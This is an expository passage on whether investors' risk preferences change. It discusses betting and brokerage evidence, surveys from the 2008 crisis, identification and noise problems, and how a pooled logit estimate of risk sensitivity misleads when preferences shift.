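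Evidence from horse racing favours the rival account on losses. Suhonen and Saastamoinen (*How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?*, 2018) followed individual bettors through sequences of wagers. After gains, people placed riskier bets and mostly spent what they had won, much like the participants in the die game. After losses, they became more cautious, which Suhonen and Saastamoinen call a "playing safe effect".

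Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, found the same pattern in an experiment where participants tended to choose negatively skewed lotteries. They took more risk after a gain and less after a loss, whether the result was realised or on paper made little difference. A slowly adjusting reference point does not easily explain this, because realising a loss could return a person to their ordinary level of caution but would not make them more cautious than someone with no earlier gains or losses.

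The horse-race bettors also wanted to break even, but Suhonen and Saastamoinen found that they might try to do so with less risky bets. Someone who is €20 down could make €20 in profit by betting either €2 on an outsider or €40 on a favourite. If the odds are fair, the outsider wins one time in eleven and the favourite two times in three.

Which of these bets is riskier depends on the measure. Per euro staked, the outsider has 20 times the variance of the favourite. In total euros, the large bet on the favourite has the higher variance, at 800 compared with 40 for the small bet on the outsider. Two analysts could therefore study the same attempt to break even and disagree about whether the loss had made the person bolder. Some of the conflict in this literature may come from such differences in measure.

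### From bettors to investors

Betting records are convenient for measuring risk preferences, but bettors' preferences are unlikely to be typical. The average bet loses money because the bookmaker keeps a margin, so people who bet regularly must enjoy it, misjudge their chances or value a small chance of a big win, whereas most investors expect to profit by holding their investments. A bet also ends within hours or days, but an investor can hold a losing stock for years without having to accept the loss as final.

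The best evidence that investors also respond to their own results comes from an online brokerage with about 190,000 traders in more than 150 countries. Whenever traders open a position, the brokerage requires them to set a loss and a gain at which they will sell, and it records every later change to these limits. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) uses these records to compare what traders planned with what they did.

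Most traders planned to accept only a small loss but wait for a larger gain. But after losses they loosened their loss limit to stay in the position, and after gains they sold before reaching their gain limit. By the time positions closed, the great majority had gain limits smaller than their loss limits.

The two strategies produce very different results even when every gamble is fair. Suppose a person can toss a coin up to three times, winning or losing €10 each time:

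| Final result | Stop after the first loss | Stop after the first win |
|---|---|---|
| +€30 | 1/8 | 0 |
| +€10 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| €0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| −€10 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| −€30 | 0 | 1/8 |

A person making a series of bets can plan to stop after a small loss but continue after gains, which offers a small chance of a large gain. The opposite plan, to stop after a small gain but continue after losses, carries a small chance of a large loss. Both strategies have an average result of zero. In experiments with 2,621 participants, Heimer and colleagues found that over 80% of plans resembled the first strategy and only 7% the second. The average participant set a gain limit more than three times as high as the loss limit. When people made their choices one at a time, however, they were more likely to stop after winning than after losing.

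Heimer and colleagues show that prospect theory can explain both the plans and the departures from them without changing its parameters. Before the first toss, the €30 prize has a probability of 1/8, and people tend to overweight small probabilities of large gains. After two wins, the person can keep €20 or take one even toss that leaves them with €10 or €30. Each extra euro gained matters less than the last, so keeping the €20 looks better. After losses, another toss looks attractive because each extra euro lost also matters less than the last.

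Selling winners early does not necessarily contradict the house-money effect, because the traders were deciding whether to keep an existing position, while the bettors were deciding how much to stake on a new one. A trader who sells a winning stock might use the proceeds to buy something riskier, so an analyst would have to look at the whole portfolio, not only the sale, to know whether the trader had become more cautious.

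Investors tend to hold losing investments longer than winning ones, a pattern called the disposition effect. Andrikogiannopoulou and colleagues applied the preferences they had estimated from bettors to a portfolio problem and found that prospect theory explains the prevalence of the disposition effect better than economists had thought. This connects betting to investing only indirectly, because it shows that preferences like the bettors' could produce the effect without showing that investors have those preferences.

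*Fully Closed Individual Responses to Realized Gains and Losses* comes closer to a direct test. When a mutual fund closes, its investors have to sell at a time they did not choose, some at a gain and some at a loss. How much they then reinvested depended on whether they had gained or lost. Mental accounting could explain this difference, but taxes and portfolio rebalancing could not. Because the closure forced the sale, the result also can't come from investors choosing to sell when they already wanted less risk.

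A brokerage record usually includes the purchase price and date of each holding, so an analyst can calculate an investor's paper and realised gains at each decision. Conv-FinRe's simulator showed participants their portfolio's return at each step, but the utility formula has no term for this return. If a paper gain made a participant willing to buy Tesla, the model could represent the change only as a lower λ or γ for the whole six weeks, or as noise.

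## Other changes that look like a change of preference

An investor who moves money out of stocks may have become more averse to risk. Or she may expect lower returns from stocks, have lost some wealth or a secure job, have a different set of funds to choose from, or have made a mistake. An analyst can infer her risk preference from her choices only if he knows what she believed, what she could choose from and what limits she faced. Economists call the difficulty of separating these explanations the identification problem.

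The portfolio rule from the earlier examples illustrates it:

share in the fund = expected return above the safe rate / (θ × variance)

| | Expected return above the safe rate | Variance | Risk aversion θ | Share in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 6 points | 0.04 | 3 | 50% |
| She expects half the return | 3 points | 0.04 | 3 | 25% |
| She expects twice the variance | 6 points | 0.08 | 3 | 25% |
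| Her risk aversion doubles | 6 points | 0.04 | 6 | 25% |

An analyst who sees only that the share fell to 25% cannot tell the last three rows apart. A longer record of holdings doesn't help, because the investor's forecast may have changed before each new decision. Past prices don't establish what she should have expected either. If annual returns have a standard deviation of 20%, an average over 25 years has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so one careful investor could easily forecast 3 points and another 6 from the same data.

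Conv-FinRe assumes that people expect last week's mean return to continue. If a participant comes to expect only half that return, her utility becomes 0.5r − λv − γd, which has the same trade-off between return and risk as if both λ and γ had doubled.

### What British investors expected in 2008 and 2009

Necker and Ziegelmeyer (2013) point out that the financial crisis may have changed people's expectations as well as their attitudes to risk. Weber, Weber and Nosić (2013), in *Who takes Risks When and Why*, measured both. They surveyed customers of Barclays' online brokerage every three months from September 2008 to June 2009. In each round, customers divided an imaginary £100,000 between the British stock market and a safe investment paying 4%. They also forecast the market's return, rated its risk and prospects on seven-point scales, and rated how strongly they agreed that they were likely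 to invest a significant sum in a high-risk investment.

| Average answer | Sept 2008 | Dec 2008 | March 2009 | June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share put in stocks | 56.0% | 52.8% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Stated willingness to take risk (1–7) | 3.34 | 3.63 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| How risky the market seems (1–7) | 4.76 | 5.17 | 5.15 | 4.52 |
| How good returns will be (1–7) | 3.50 | 3.67 | 3.84 | 4.20 |
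| Forecast return over three months | 1.57% | 3.57% | 5.42% | 4.25% |

The share customers put in stocks changed significantly each time, while their stated willingness to take risk did not. Customers who changed their ratings of the market's risk and prospects were also more likely to change their allocation. Weber and colleagues conclude that investors took less risk because they saw the market differently, not because their attitude to risk had changed.

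Their own estimates support only part of this conclusion. The ratings help to explain which investors reduced their share in stocks, but not why the average share fell. A one-point rise in the return rating was associated with a share 2.6 percentage points higher, and a one-point rise in the risk rating with a share 1.5 percentage points lower. Given how the average ratings changed, these estimates predict that the average share would fall by about 0.1 percentage points between September and December and rise by 0.5 between December and March. It actually fell by 3.2 and 6.3 percentage points. Errors in the ratings probably make the estimated effects too small, but larger effects would not explain the fall between December and March, because investors on average rated the market as slightly less risky and more promising in March than in December.

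The stable average also hides individual changes. Of the 89 customers who answered all four times, just over 56% stayed within one point on the seven-point attitude scale, and the rest moved further. Agreement with another statement, "I am a financial risk taker", rose slightly between September and December, while customers were losing money. Weber and colleagues suggest that some customers inferred from their losses that they were bigger risk takers than they had thought. If so, investment results can change how people describe themselves without changing how they feel about risk.

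Guiso and colleagues object, with some justification, that this survey began too late. British shares had fallen by about 12% in the three months before the first round, so customers may already have become more cautious than they were in 2007. But over 90% of them answered the first round before 12 September, a few days before Lehman Brothers collapsed, and the market then fell by about 25% in three months. So even if the survey missed an earlier change in attitudes, its late start does not explain why stated attitudes stayed flat through the worst of the crash while the same people moved money out of stocks.

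The British and Italian samples also differed. About 93% of the British customers were men, their median income was twice the national figure, and only 479 of the 19,251 people invited completed the first round. *How return and risk experiences shape investor beliefs and preferences* also matched brokerage records with monthly surveys, and found that good past returns raised both investors' expectations and their stated risk tolerance, so beliefs and attitudes can change together.

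### Whether fear is a belief or a preference

The British customers' numerical forecasts lead to a very different conclusion. The average forecast return rose from September to March, while the customers put less and less into stocks. If the safe investment pays 1% a quarter, applying the portfolio rule to their average forecasts of return and volatility gives a θ of about 4 in September, 18 in March and 7.5 in June. An analyst who trusted those forecasts would conclude that risk aversion had more than quadrupled in six months and then fallen by more than half.

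Weber and colleagues interpret the forecasts differently. Changes in the forecasts did not predict changes in allocation, but changes in the seven-point ratings did. They argue that the ratings capture hopes and fears that people leave out of their numerical forecasts, and that people invest according to these feelings.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. If an investor finds the same price swings more frightening than before, Weber and colleagues count this as a change in perceived risk, not in her attitude to risk. Conv-FinRe calculates variance from prices, so it would record her greater fear as a rise in volatility sensitivity, λ. Someone could therefore accept the British evidence and still expect λ to change in a crash.

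### Wealth and portfolios left alone

Many economic models predict that people take more risk as they become richer. In one common version, a person wants to protect a minimum standard of living, so she keeps a fixed sum safe and invests the rest in stocks. If she has $100,000 and keeps $50,000 safe, half of her wealth is in stocks. If her wealth grows by 10%, she still needs to keep only $50,000 safe, so the share in stocks rises to about 55%.

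*Do Wealth Fluctuations Generate Time-Varying Risk Aversion?* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2008) tested this prediction on American households surveyed between 1984 and 2003. Among households that kept holding stocks, a 10% rise in wealth went with a fall in the share held in stocks from 50% to only 49.87%. Households that became richer were more likely to start investing in stocks, but this doesn't require a change in risk aversion. If following the market costs $100 worth of time a year, it isn't worthwhile for someone with $1,000 to invest, but it may be for someone with $100,000 and the same θ.

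The households also left their portfolios largely alone. Brunnermeier and Nagel calculated how much each household's share in stocks would have changed if it had neither bought nor sold any. The actual changes were about three quarters as large, and about 65% as large among households that reported trading. Some households probably forgot to report trades, which would exaggerate the inertia, but forgetting would have to be extremely common to explain all of it. Inertia remained strong even after large gains or losses, so Brunnermeier and Nagel suspect that the cause is inattention rather than the cost of trading.

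Inertia can look like a change of preference. Suppose an investor has $50,000 in the stock fund and $50,000 in the safe account, which implies a θ of 3. If the fund falls by 20% and she does nothing, the fund makes up 44% of her savings and the implied θ is 3.4. If instead she receives a $25,000 bonus and leaves it in the safe account, the fund's share falls to 40% and θ appears to rise to 3.75. Guiso and colleagues avoided using portfolio shares to measure changes in preference because the method assumes that people adjust their holdings immediately.

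Inertia also weakens the evidence that risk aversion doesn't depend on wealth, because people who ignore their portfolios would not act on a new preference. Brunnermeier and Nagel therefore checked whether households adjusted their portfolios later. By their largest estimate, 10% more wealth in one period would raise the share in the next from 50% to 50.4%, far short of the model's prediction.

Lottery winners provide a cleaner test, because chance decides who becomes richer. In *Financial Windfalls, Portfolio Allocations, and Risk Preferences*, Briggs, Cesarini and colleagues found that winning $100,000 in a Swedish lottery reduced the risky share of a household's portfolio by 5 percentage points. They show that this fall is consistent with constant relative risk aversion, and even with risk aversion that declines as wealth grows, so it need not mean that winners became more cautious.

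Future wages can make an investor's risk preference appear to change when it hasn't. Take the earlier investor, who has $100,000 in savings and safe future wages worth another $100,000, and who wants a quarter of the total, or $50,000, in stocks. If she wins $100,000, a quarter of the new total is $75,000. She buys more stocks, but their share of her savings falls from 50% to 37.5%. An analyst who ignores her wages would estimate that θ had risen from 3 to 4.

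### Income risk

Wages can also become riskier. Suppose the same investor, before any win, moves to a job in finance where her pay falls when stock prices do. If her future wages now respond to the market as $20,000 in stocks would, she puts only $30,000 of her savings into the fund to reach the $50,000 exposure she wants. The analyst then infers a θ of 5 instead of 3.

How often this matters depends on how closely wages follow the stock market. Brunnermeier and Nagel cite evidence that the link is generally weak, and their results hardly changed when they accounted for a household's wages relative to its wealth. The Italian bank survey also showed no sign that people with secure incomes became less cautious than others in the crisis. But for a worker whose employer is failing, income risk could easily matter more than any change in preference.

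A change in a person's wealth or income risk can look like a change of preference even when the questions are about gambles with known odds. Stating the odds removes disagreement about the chance of winning, but people still answer with their own savings and jobs in mind. Guiso and colleagues accept that anything affecting a person's willingness to take risk, including wealth and income risk, could affect their measures.

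### Limits and advice

A limit on what people can choose may hide a real change in preference. With an expected return of 6 points and a variance of 0.04, an investor with a θ of 1 wants to borrow and put 150% of her savings in stocks. If she cannot borrow, she holds 100%, and the analyst infers a θ of 1.5. If her true θ then rises to 1.4, she wants 107% and still holds 100%. Her risk aversion has increased by 40%, but the estimate stays at 1.5. If her bank later lets her borrow, her holding will rise and she will seem to have become bolder.

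Advice can have a similar effect if the client follows it without much thought. In the three-stock menu used earlier, a client who ignores risk chooses the best recent performer, A, 72% of the time and the calmest stock, C, 7% of the time. Suppose an adviser always recommends C and the client accepts without thinking in half of her decisions. She then chooses C 53% of the time and A 36% of the time. An analyst who didn't know about the adviser would think she had become much more cautious.

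The error can also reinforce itself. If the adviser estimates λ and γ from the client's past choices, the recommendations she accepted become evidence that they suited her. If she then switched to a bolder adviser, her preferences would appear to have changed. If she followed the language models that Bakshi and colleagues tested, one careless answer about risk could also shift her record substantially. A firm can reduce the problem by recording what it recommended before each decision and giving less weight to choices that merely followed the recommendation.

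### Choices made in error

Random choices can look like a taste for risk or a dislike of it, depending on how the task is designed, so they do not always cancel out. Suppose a questionnaire offers ten choices between a safe and a risky option. Someone who answers at random picks the safe option five times on average. Those answers look risk averse if a risk-neutral person would pick the safe option four times, and risk seeking if a risk-neutral person would pick it seven times.

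Random answers to the Italian survey's gamble would be heavily biased towards caution. A client who said yes or no at random would accept the first offer, only €100, half the time, and so would appear extremely risk averse.

Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, found that this problem had distorted research on cognitive ability and risk aversion. Some studies had reported that people with higher cognitive ability were more averse to risk, and others that they were less averse. Across 30 studies with 62 effect sizes, they found no credible link. People with lower cognitive ability made more errors, and the apparent link depended on whether errors in the task looked like caution or boldness. The researchers warn that anything that reduces attention or motivation could produce the same false result. An investor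 who is tired, rushed or upset during a crash might therefore seem to have a new risk preference when she is only choosing less carefully.

Standard random-utility models include a random term to account for errors. We would expect a more risk-averse person to choose the safer option more often, but Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, showed that these models can sharply violate this rule. This may bias estimates or leave the preference unidentified.

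Take a choice between a certain $24 and an even chance of $12 or $36. A common utility function gives x dollars the value x^(1 − θ) / (1 − θ), or the logarithm of x when θ is 1. With the logit formula and the usual noise scale of 1, the chance of choosing the certain amount is:

| θ | Chance of choosing the certain $24 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 59% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 50.3% |

As θ rises, the safe option becomes better relative to the gamble, but all the differences in utility shrink. The noise stays the same size, so it eventually outweighs them. A person who chooses the safe option 54% of the time could have a θ of 1 or of about 0.05. If her rate falls from 59% to 54%, the analyst cannot tell from this choice alone whether she has become bolder or more cautious.

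Conv-FinRe avoids this problem because λ and γ multiply fixed measures of risk. Raising λ always lowers the odds of choosing a more volatile stock over a less volatile one.

Sung and Wincelberg's *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) shows that the problem is wider than earlier work suggested. It persists in the two most common families of utility function even if the analyst lets the amount of noise differ between people and, within broad limits, between menus. In their example, Anne is more risk-averse (θ = 0.8) than Bob (θ = 0.3), and Bob's choices are noisier. When they choose between a certain $8 and an even chance of $4 or $12, the model predicts that Anne takes the certain amount 60% of the time and Bob 57%. When all the amounts triple, it predicts 62% for Anne and 65% for Bob, so Bob now takes the certain amount more often.

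The reversal happens because tripling the stakes multiplies Anne's utility differences by only 1.25 but Bob's by 2.16, so noise affects Bob's choices much less than before. For the same reason, if an investor's savings triple during the record, an analyst who uses such a model might estimate a different θ even if the investor's preferences haven't changed.

Apesteguia and Ballester address this problem with a model in which θ varies randomly from one choice to the next and the person picks the best option for that θ without error. Sung and Wincelberg object that such a model cannot explain why a person who is always risk averse would sometimes choose a gamble over a guaranteed payment equal to the gamble's average. They prefer to keep the noise and replace the utility function.

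### Choices and stated values

Researchers can also ask people what a gamble is worth to them instead of offering a choice. In many experiments, people seem more risk averse when they choose than when they state a value, and some psychologists have concluded that stable preferences do not exist. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) point out that the two methods can disagree even if the preference is stable, because one may be noisier than the other.

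Suppose a gamble is worth $12 to someone and the alternative is a certain $14. If her errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $2 when she states a value, she will state a value below $14 in 84% of cases. If the standard deviation is $4 when she chooses, she will take the $14 in only 69% of cases. She seems less risk averse when choosing, although the gamble is worth $12 to her in both tasks.

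O'Donoghue and colleagues worked out which combinations of results stable preferences could produce and compared them with the results of 747 experiments. Between 80% and 90% of the experiments were consistent with stable preferences. But 424 of them had recorded both choices and stated values from the same people, which allowed a stronger test. Using these individual records, the researchers rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. People seemed more risk averse in their choices in roughly half of the groups and in their stated values in the other half.

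The stronger test assumes that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, so some of the rejections may come from that assumption. Stability here also means agreement between two methods, not over time. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about constancy tests that use only group averages, which can easily miss changes within individuals.

### Data that would separate the explanations

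A record of choices is much more informative if the investor also states what she expects at the time of each decision. If her forecast halves when her holding does, the portfolio rule can explain the smaller holding without a change in θ. The British survey suggests asking her both for a number and how risky the market feels to her, since the two can move in opposite directions. Also offering her a small gamble with known odds would help to show whether her caution extends beyond the stock market.

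Account balances with dated trades help separate decisions from inertia, because they show whether the share of a person's portfolio held in stocks fell because she sold or because prices fell. But the analyst needs balances from every account, and Weber and colleagues note that complete information on a person's holdings at all banks is hardly ever available. Wages and debts matter too, for the reasons given above.

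Researchers can measure error directly by giving people the same choice twice. In two older experiments that Weber and colleagues describe, people faced the same options about ten days apart and chose differently 25–30% of the time. If a person picks her preferred option with probability p each time, the chance that her two choices differ is 2p(1 − p). A rate of 25–30% then implies that she picks her preferred option about 82–85% of the time.

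An analyst can ask the same questions again after a year. If answers change only because of error, switches towards the safe option should be about as common as switches towards the risky one. Suppose an investor answers 40 such questions twice and changes 11 answers, which is within the normal range. If 10 of the 11 changes are towards safety, error alone is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. The changes could still be due to a lost job or a fall in her savings, so the analyst would also need to know her income and balances.

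## What a constant estimate recovers when the preference moves

Suppose an analyst has ruled out changed forecasts, lost wages and careless answers, and an investor's λ did change during the record. If the analyst fits a single λ, the estimate still converges as the record grows. But it may not match the investor's λ at any time, and it usually differs from the average λ over the record.

### The best-fitting value

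Maximum likelihood estimation picks the parameter value that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the model is correct, this value approaches the true one as data accumulate. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) shows that the estimate still approaches a definite limit when the model is wrong, but that this limit may not be the quantity the analyst wanted.

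The limit is the value at which the model's probabilities come closest to the true ones. Suppose a person picks the first of two options with probability p, and the model gives that option a probability of q. Statisticians measure the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Stanford's lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) show that, in a large sample, the average log-likelihood equals a constant minus the divergence, so maximising the likelihood minimises the divergence.

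White's 1982 results assume that every observation comes from the same distribution, which isn't true of choices from changing menus. *Model selection principles in misspecified models* (Lv and Liu, 2010) extends these results to independent observations with different distributions, for a family of models that includes the two-option logit. One person's successive decisions may also depend on each other. White's later monograph covers dependent data, according to a review by the statistician Cosma Shalizi.

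### A choice between two stocks

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a riskier stock and a calmer one. The riskier stock has a return advantage of 1, and its variance exceeds the other's by g, the variance gap. Leaving drawdown aside, its utility advantage is 1 − λg, and the logit model gives the chance of choosing it:

P(λ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − λg)))

The best-fitting λ follows in four steps:

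1. Let y be 1 if the person picks the riskier stock and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of one choice is y × log P + (1 − y) × log(1 − P).
2. The slope of this expression with respect to λ is −g × (y − P).
3. At the maximum, the slopes for all the choices add up to zero.
4. In a long record, the share of riskier choices under given conditions approaches the true probability, p. The best-fitting λ therefore solves

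sum of g × (p − P(λ)) = 0

Lv and Liu derive the same condition in a more general form. Since g × y is the extra variance a person accepts in one choice, the pooled estimate makes the model predict the correct total over the whole record. Its predictions for particular parts of the record may still be wrong.

Take a variance gap of 1, with a λ of 0 in half of the decisions and 3 in the rest:

| | True λ | True chance of the riskier stock | Chance predicted by the pooled λ |
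|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0 | 73% | 43% |
| Second half | 3 | 12% | 43% |

The person chooses the riskier stock 42.5% of the time overall. Setting 1 − λ equal to log(0.425 / 0.575), or −0.30, gives a pooled λ of 1.30, which is below the plain average of 1.5.

The estimate is lower than the average because choices change little once λ is extreme. At a λ of 3, the person already avoids the riskier stock 88% of the time, so even a λ of 10 could raise that by at most 12 percentage points. The estimate is therefore closer than the average to the λ at which the person is indifferent between the two stocks. That value is 1 here, whereas a person indifferent to risk has a λ of 0. If λ had been 0 in one half and 1 in the other, the estimate would be 0.53, slightly above the average of 0.5.

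### How much each decision counts

When λ changes only a little, the difference between the true and predicted probabilities is roughly

p − P(λ) ≈ −g × p(1 − p) × (true λ − pooled λ)

Substituting this into the condition above shows that the pooled estimate is approximately a weighted average of the true values, in which each decision has the weight

g² × p(1 − p)

The gap is squared because it enters twice. λ affects utility more when the gap is large, and the condition multiplies each error by the gap. The factor p(1 − p) is highest, at 0.25, when the two options are equally likely to be chosen, and close to zero when the choice is nearly certain.

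The formula is unreliable for large changes in λ. In the example above, it gives 1.04 when p is calculated from the true values of λ and 1.5 when p is calculated from the pooled value. It becomes exact if the analyst averages p(1 − p) over the range of utilities between the true and pooled values. The weights are then 0.235 for the decisions with λ = 0 and 0.180 for those with λ = 3, and the formula gives 1.30.

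Medical statisticians face the same problem when the effect of a treatment changes over time. Their standard survival model, the Cox model, gives the probability that a particular patient is the next to die, using a formula like the logit for a choice among stocks. *Conditional survival given covariates and marginal survival* (Duroux, Chauvel and O'Quigley, 2016) shows that a constant coefficient can approximate an average of the changing one, weighted by the variance of the patient characteristic. For a choice between two options, the corresponding variance is g² × p(1 − p). For a choice among ten stocks, it is the variance of their v values, with each stock weighted by its probability of being chosen.

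Duroux and colleagues warn that users of standard software may mistake the single coefficient for an average over time. If some patients leave the study early, the coefficient also depends on when they leave. An investor's pooled λ similarly depends on when the investor traded.

### Calm and turbulent markets

Suppose a person's λ is 0.5 in calm markets, where the variance gap is 1, and 1.0 in turbulent ones, where the gap is 2. The riskier stock's return advantage is still 1, and the person makes half of their decisions in each kind of market.

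| | True λ | Variance gap | True chance of the riskier stock | Weight | Chance predicted by the pooled λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | 1 | 62% | 0.235 | 53% |
| Turbulent | 1.0 | 2 | 27% | 0.786 | 32% |

The pooled estimate is about 0.89, above the plain average of 0.75, because turbulent decisions have more than three times the weight of calm ones. This difference in weight arises mainly because doubling the gap quadruples its square. The approximate formula gives 0.885 here, close to the exact value of 0.886. The fitted model overstates the person's caution in calm markets and understates it in turbulent ones.

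The estimate also depends on the share of decisions made in each kind of market. If only a tenth were made in turbulent markets, the pooled λ would be 0.65, compared with a plain average of 0.55. Two investors with identical preferences could get estimates of 0.65 and 0.89 just because one traded more often in turbulent markets. An analyst comparing the estimates would wrongly conclude that their preferences differed.

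This distortion mostly affects models that measure variance in raw units. Conv-FinRe standardises variance across the menu, so the gaps between stocks don't grow when every stock becomes more volatile. If all ten stocks were equally likely to be chosen, every decision would have the same weight in estimating λ. The weights in Conv-FinRe therefore differ mainly because some choices are more predictable than others, as in the example with λ values of 0 and 3.

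### More data and false precision

A longer record makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't bring it closer to either of the person's true values. The usual standard error for this example is 1 / √(0.557 × n), where n is the number of decisions. The table shows the resulting 95% intervals, centred on 0.886:

| Decisions | 95% interval | Includes λ = 0.5 (calm)? | Includes λ = 1.0 (turbulent)? |
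|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.35 to 1.42 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 | 0.62 to 1.15 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.80 to 0.97 | No | No |

The interval around the constant estimate includes both true values of λ with 24 decisions, but it narrows enough to exclude both with 1,000. The longer record therefore makes the analyst confident in a value of λ that the person never had.

White's paper is known for a partial remedy, the "sandwich" standard error, which stays valid when the model is wrong. It measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the best-fitting value, not from the true value. Using it in this example makes the intervals about 4% narrower but leaves them centred on 0.886.

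A simulation in *Estimating equations for causal survival analysis with pooled logistic regression* (2025) shows the same problem. A logistic model that ignored changes in the risk of an event over time gave biased estimates at both times tested, and its confidence intervals included the true value too rarely. Models that let this risk vary suitably over time had almost no bias, but models more flexible than necessary gave more variable estimates, especially in small samples.

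Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) show in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* that decision makers who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule would base a decision on the best-fitting value only in special cases, such as when they assumed from the start that the model's errors were negligible. Small changes to those initial beliefs can overturn the result.

One proposed type of interval widens as the model fits worse. Suppose an analyst estimates λ, a risk-preference parameter, separately from the calm and turbulent parts of a record. If the relative weights of the two parts stay the same, estimates of 0.5 and 1.0 would produce an interval twice as wide as estimates of 0.5 and 0.75, however many decisions the record contains. These intervals have the stated coverage on average across a certain class of prior beliefs about how the model is wrong, but do not guarantee it for every kind of change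 in preference.

### Leakage between λ and γ

When an analyst fits only λ, the pooled estimate always lies between the lowest and highest true values of λ. This is not guaranteed when the analyst also fits drawdown sensitivity, γ. A change in γ can then distort the estimate of λ, even if λ never changed.

Suppose λ is 0.5 throughout, while γ is 0 in calm markets and 1 in a crash. In calm markets, the riskier stock has either a higher variance or a deeper drawdown. In the crash it has both:

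| Decisions | Variance gap | Drawdown gap | True λ | True γ | Chance of the riskier stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter, calm | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 62% |
| A quarter, calm | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 73% |
| Half, crash | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 38% |

The pooled estimates are 0.88 for λ and 0.43 for γ. The person's caution in the crash came entirely from γ, but in the model a higher value of either parameter can account for it. The person showed no concern about drawdown in calm markets, which keeps the pooled γ low. Some of the extra caution in the crash is therefore attributed to λ, and the estimate of λ is about 75% too high.

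This kind of leakage occurs only when the relation between variance and drawdown changes along with the preference. If variance and drawdown had been related in the same way in both periods, and γ had changed only slightly, the pooled λ would have stayed close to 0.5.

When variance and drawdown always move together, a change in one preference can show up in the estimates of both. If the options differ by the same amount in variance as in drawdown in every decision, the choices identify only the sum λ + γ. For a given sum, Conv-FinRe's penalty on λ² + γ² is smallest when the two are equal, so the fit divides the sum evenly. If γ rises by 1 and the analyst fits the earlier and later decisions separately, both estimates will rise by about 0.5. Conv-FinRe calculates variance and drawdown from the same seven days of prices, so a stock with large swings will often have a deep drawdown too.

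### Changes in how consistently a person chooses

People may also become less consistent in their choices without changing their preferences. In the two-stock example, doubling the noise has the same effect on choices as halving the utility advantage, 1 − λg. With a gap of 1 and the weight on return fixed at 1, an inattentive person whose λ is 2 will appear to have a λ of 1.5, and one whose λ is 0.5 will appear to have a λ of 0.75. Inattention therefore makes both cautious and bold people look more moderate.

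As in the earlier questionnaire example, the direction of the error also depends on the options offered. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (2013), Andersson, Tyran and colleagues gave a large sample of Danes two lists of choices. The link between cognitive ability and risk aversion changed direction from one list to the other, and it disappeared when the model allowed the amount of noise in people's choices to vary with ability. An analyst who assumes one noise level for a whole record can make a similar error about an investor who chooses carefully in calm markets but is distracted in a crash.

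Estimating the weight on return would help. Conv-FinRe fixes both that weight and the amount of noise, but Hess (2026) explains in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* that a logit model needs only one of them fixed. If the noise is fixed and the return weight is free, a change in consistency alone moves every coefficient in the same proportion. For the inattentive person with a λ of 2, the weight on return would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the fitted λ from 2 to 1. Their ratio would stay at 2, so the analyst could see that the trade-off between return and risk hadn't changed.

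### How a penalty hides change in a short record

An analyst who suspects that a preference has changed might fit the two halves of the record separately. If the loss includes a penalty like Conv-FinRe's, this can understate the change. The penalty is added to the total loss only once, so it is as strong for 20 decisions as for 2,000, while the evidence from the choices grows with the record.

Suppose the true λ is 0 in the first half and 3 in the second, with a variance gap of 1. The penalty is λ² (α = 1), and the person's choices match the true probabilities exactly. The first half gives an estimate of 0, while the estimate for the second half depends on its length:

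| Decisions in each half | Estimated λ in the second half |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1.5 |
| 120 | 2.6 |
| 1,200 | 2.95 |

With 12 decisions in each half, close to what a Conv-FinRe record provides, the penalty halves the estimated change, even without sampling error. Similar estimates from two short halves are therefore weak evidence that a preference stayed constant.

### What happens to the advice

An adviser who relies on a pooled estimate may recommend a stock that is never the client's best choice. Take the client whose λ is 0.5 in calm markets and 1.0 in turbulent ones, with a pooled estimate of 0.89. The table gives the utility of three stocks under each value, using the same menu throughout so that only λ changes:

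| Stock | Return r | Variance v | Calm, λ = 0.5 | Turbulent, λ = 1.0 | Pooled, λ = 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.17 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| F | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The client prefers D in calm markets and F in turbulent ones, with E second in both. The pooled estimate ranks E first. It would also lead the adviser to rank F above D in calm markets, the reverse of the client's order.

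A benchmark that treated the pooled ranking as the rational one would penalise a model for recommending D in a calm market, even though D was best for the client. On the three-stock menu used earlier to explain the logit model, with γ set to zero, the pooled value gives the same ranking as the turbulent-market value, so advice based on it would be wrong only in calm markets.

### When the error is harmless

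A pooled estimate is good enough for some purposes. It reproduces the total extra variance that a person accepted, so a firm could use it to forecast how much variance a client will take on over several years, provided that the mix of decisions and preferences stays the same. A forecast for next week would be less reliable if the firm already knew that the market was turbulent.

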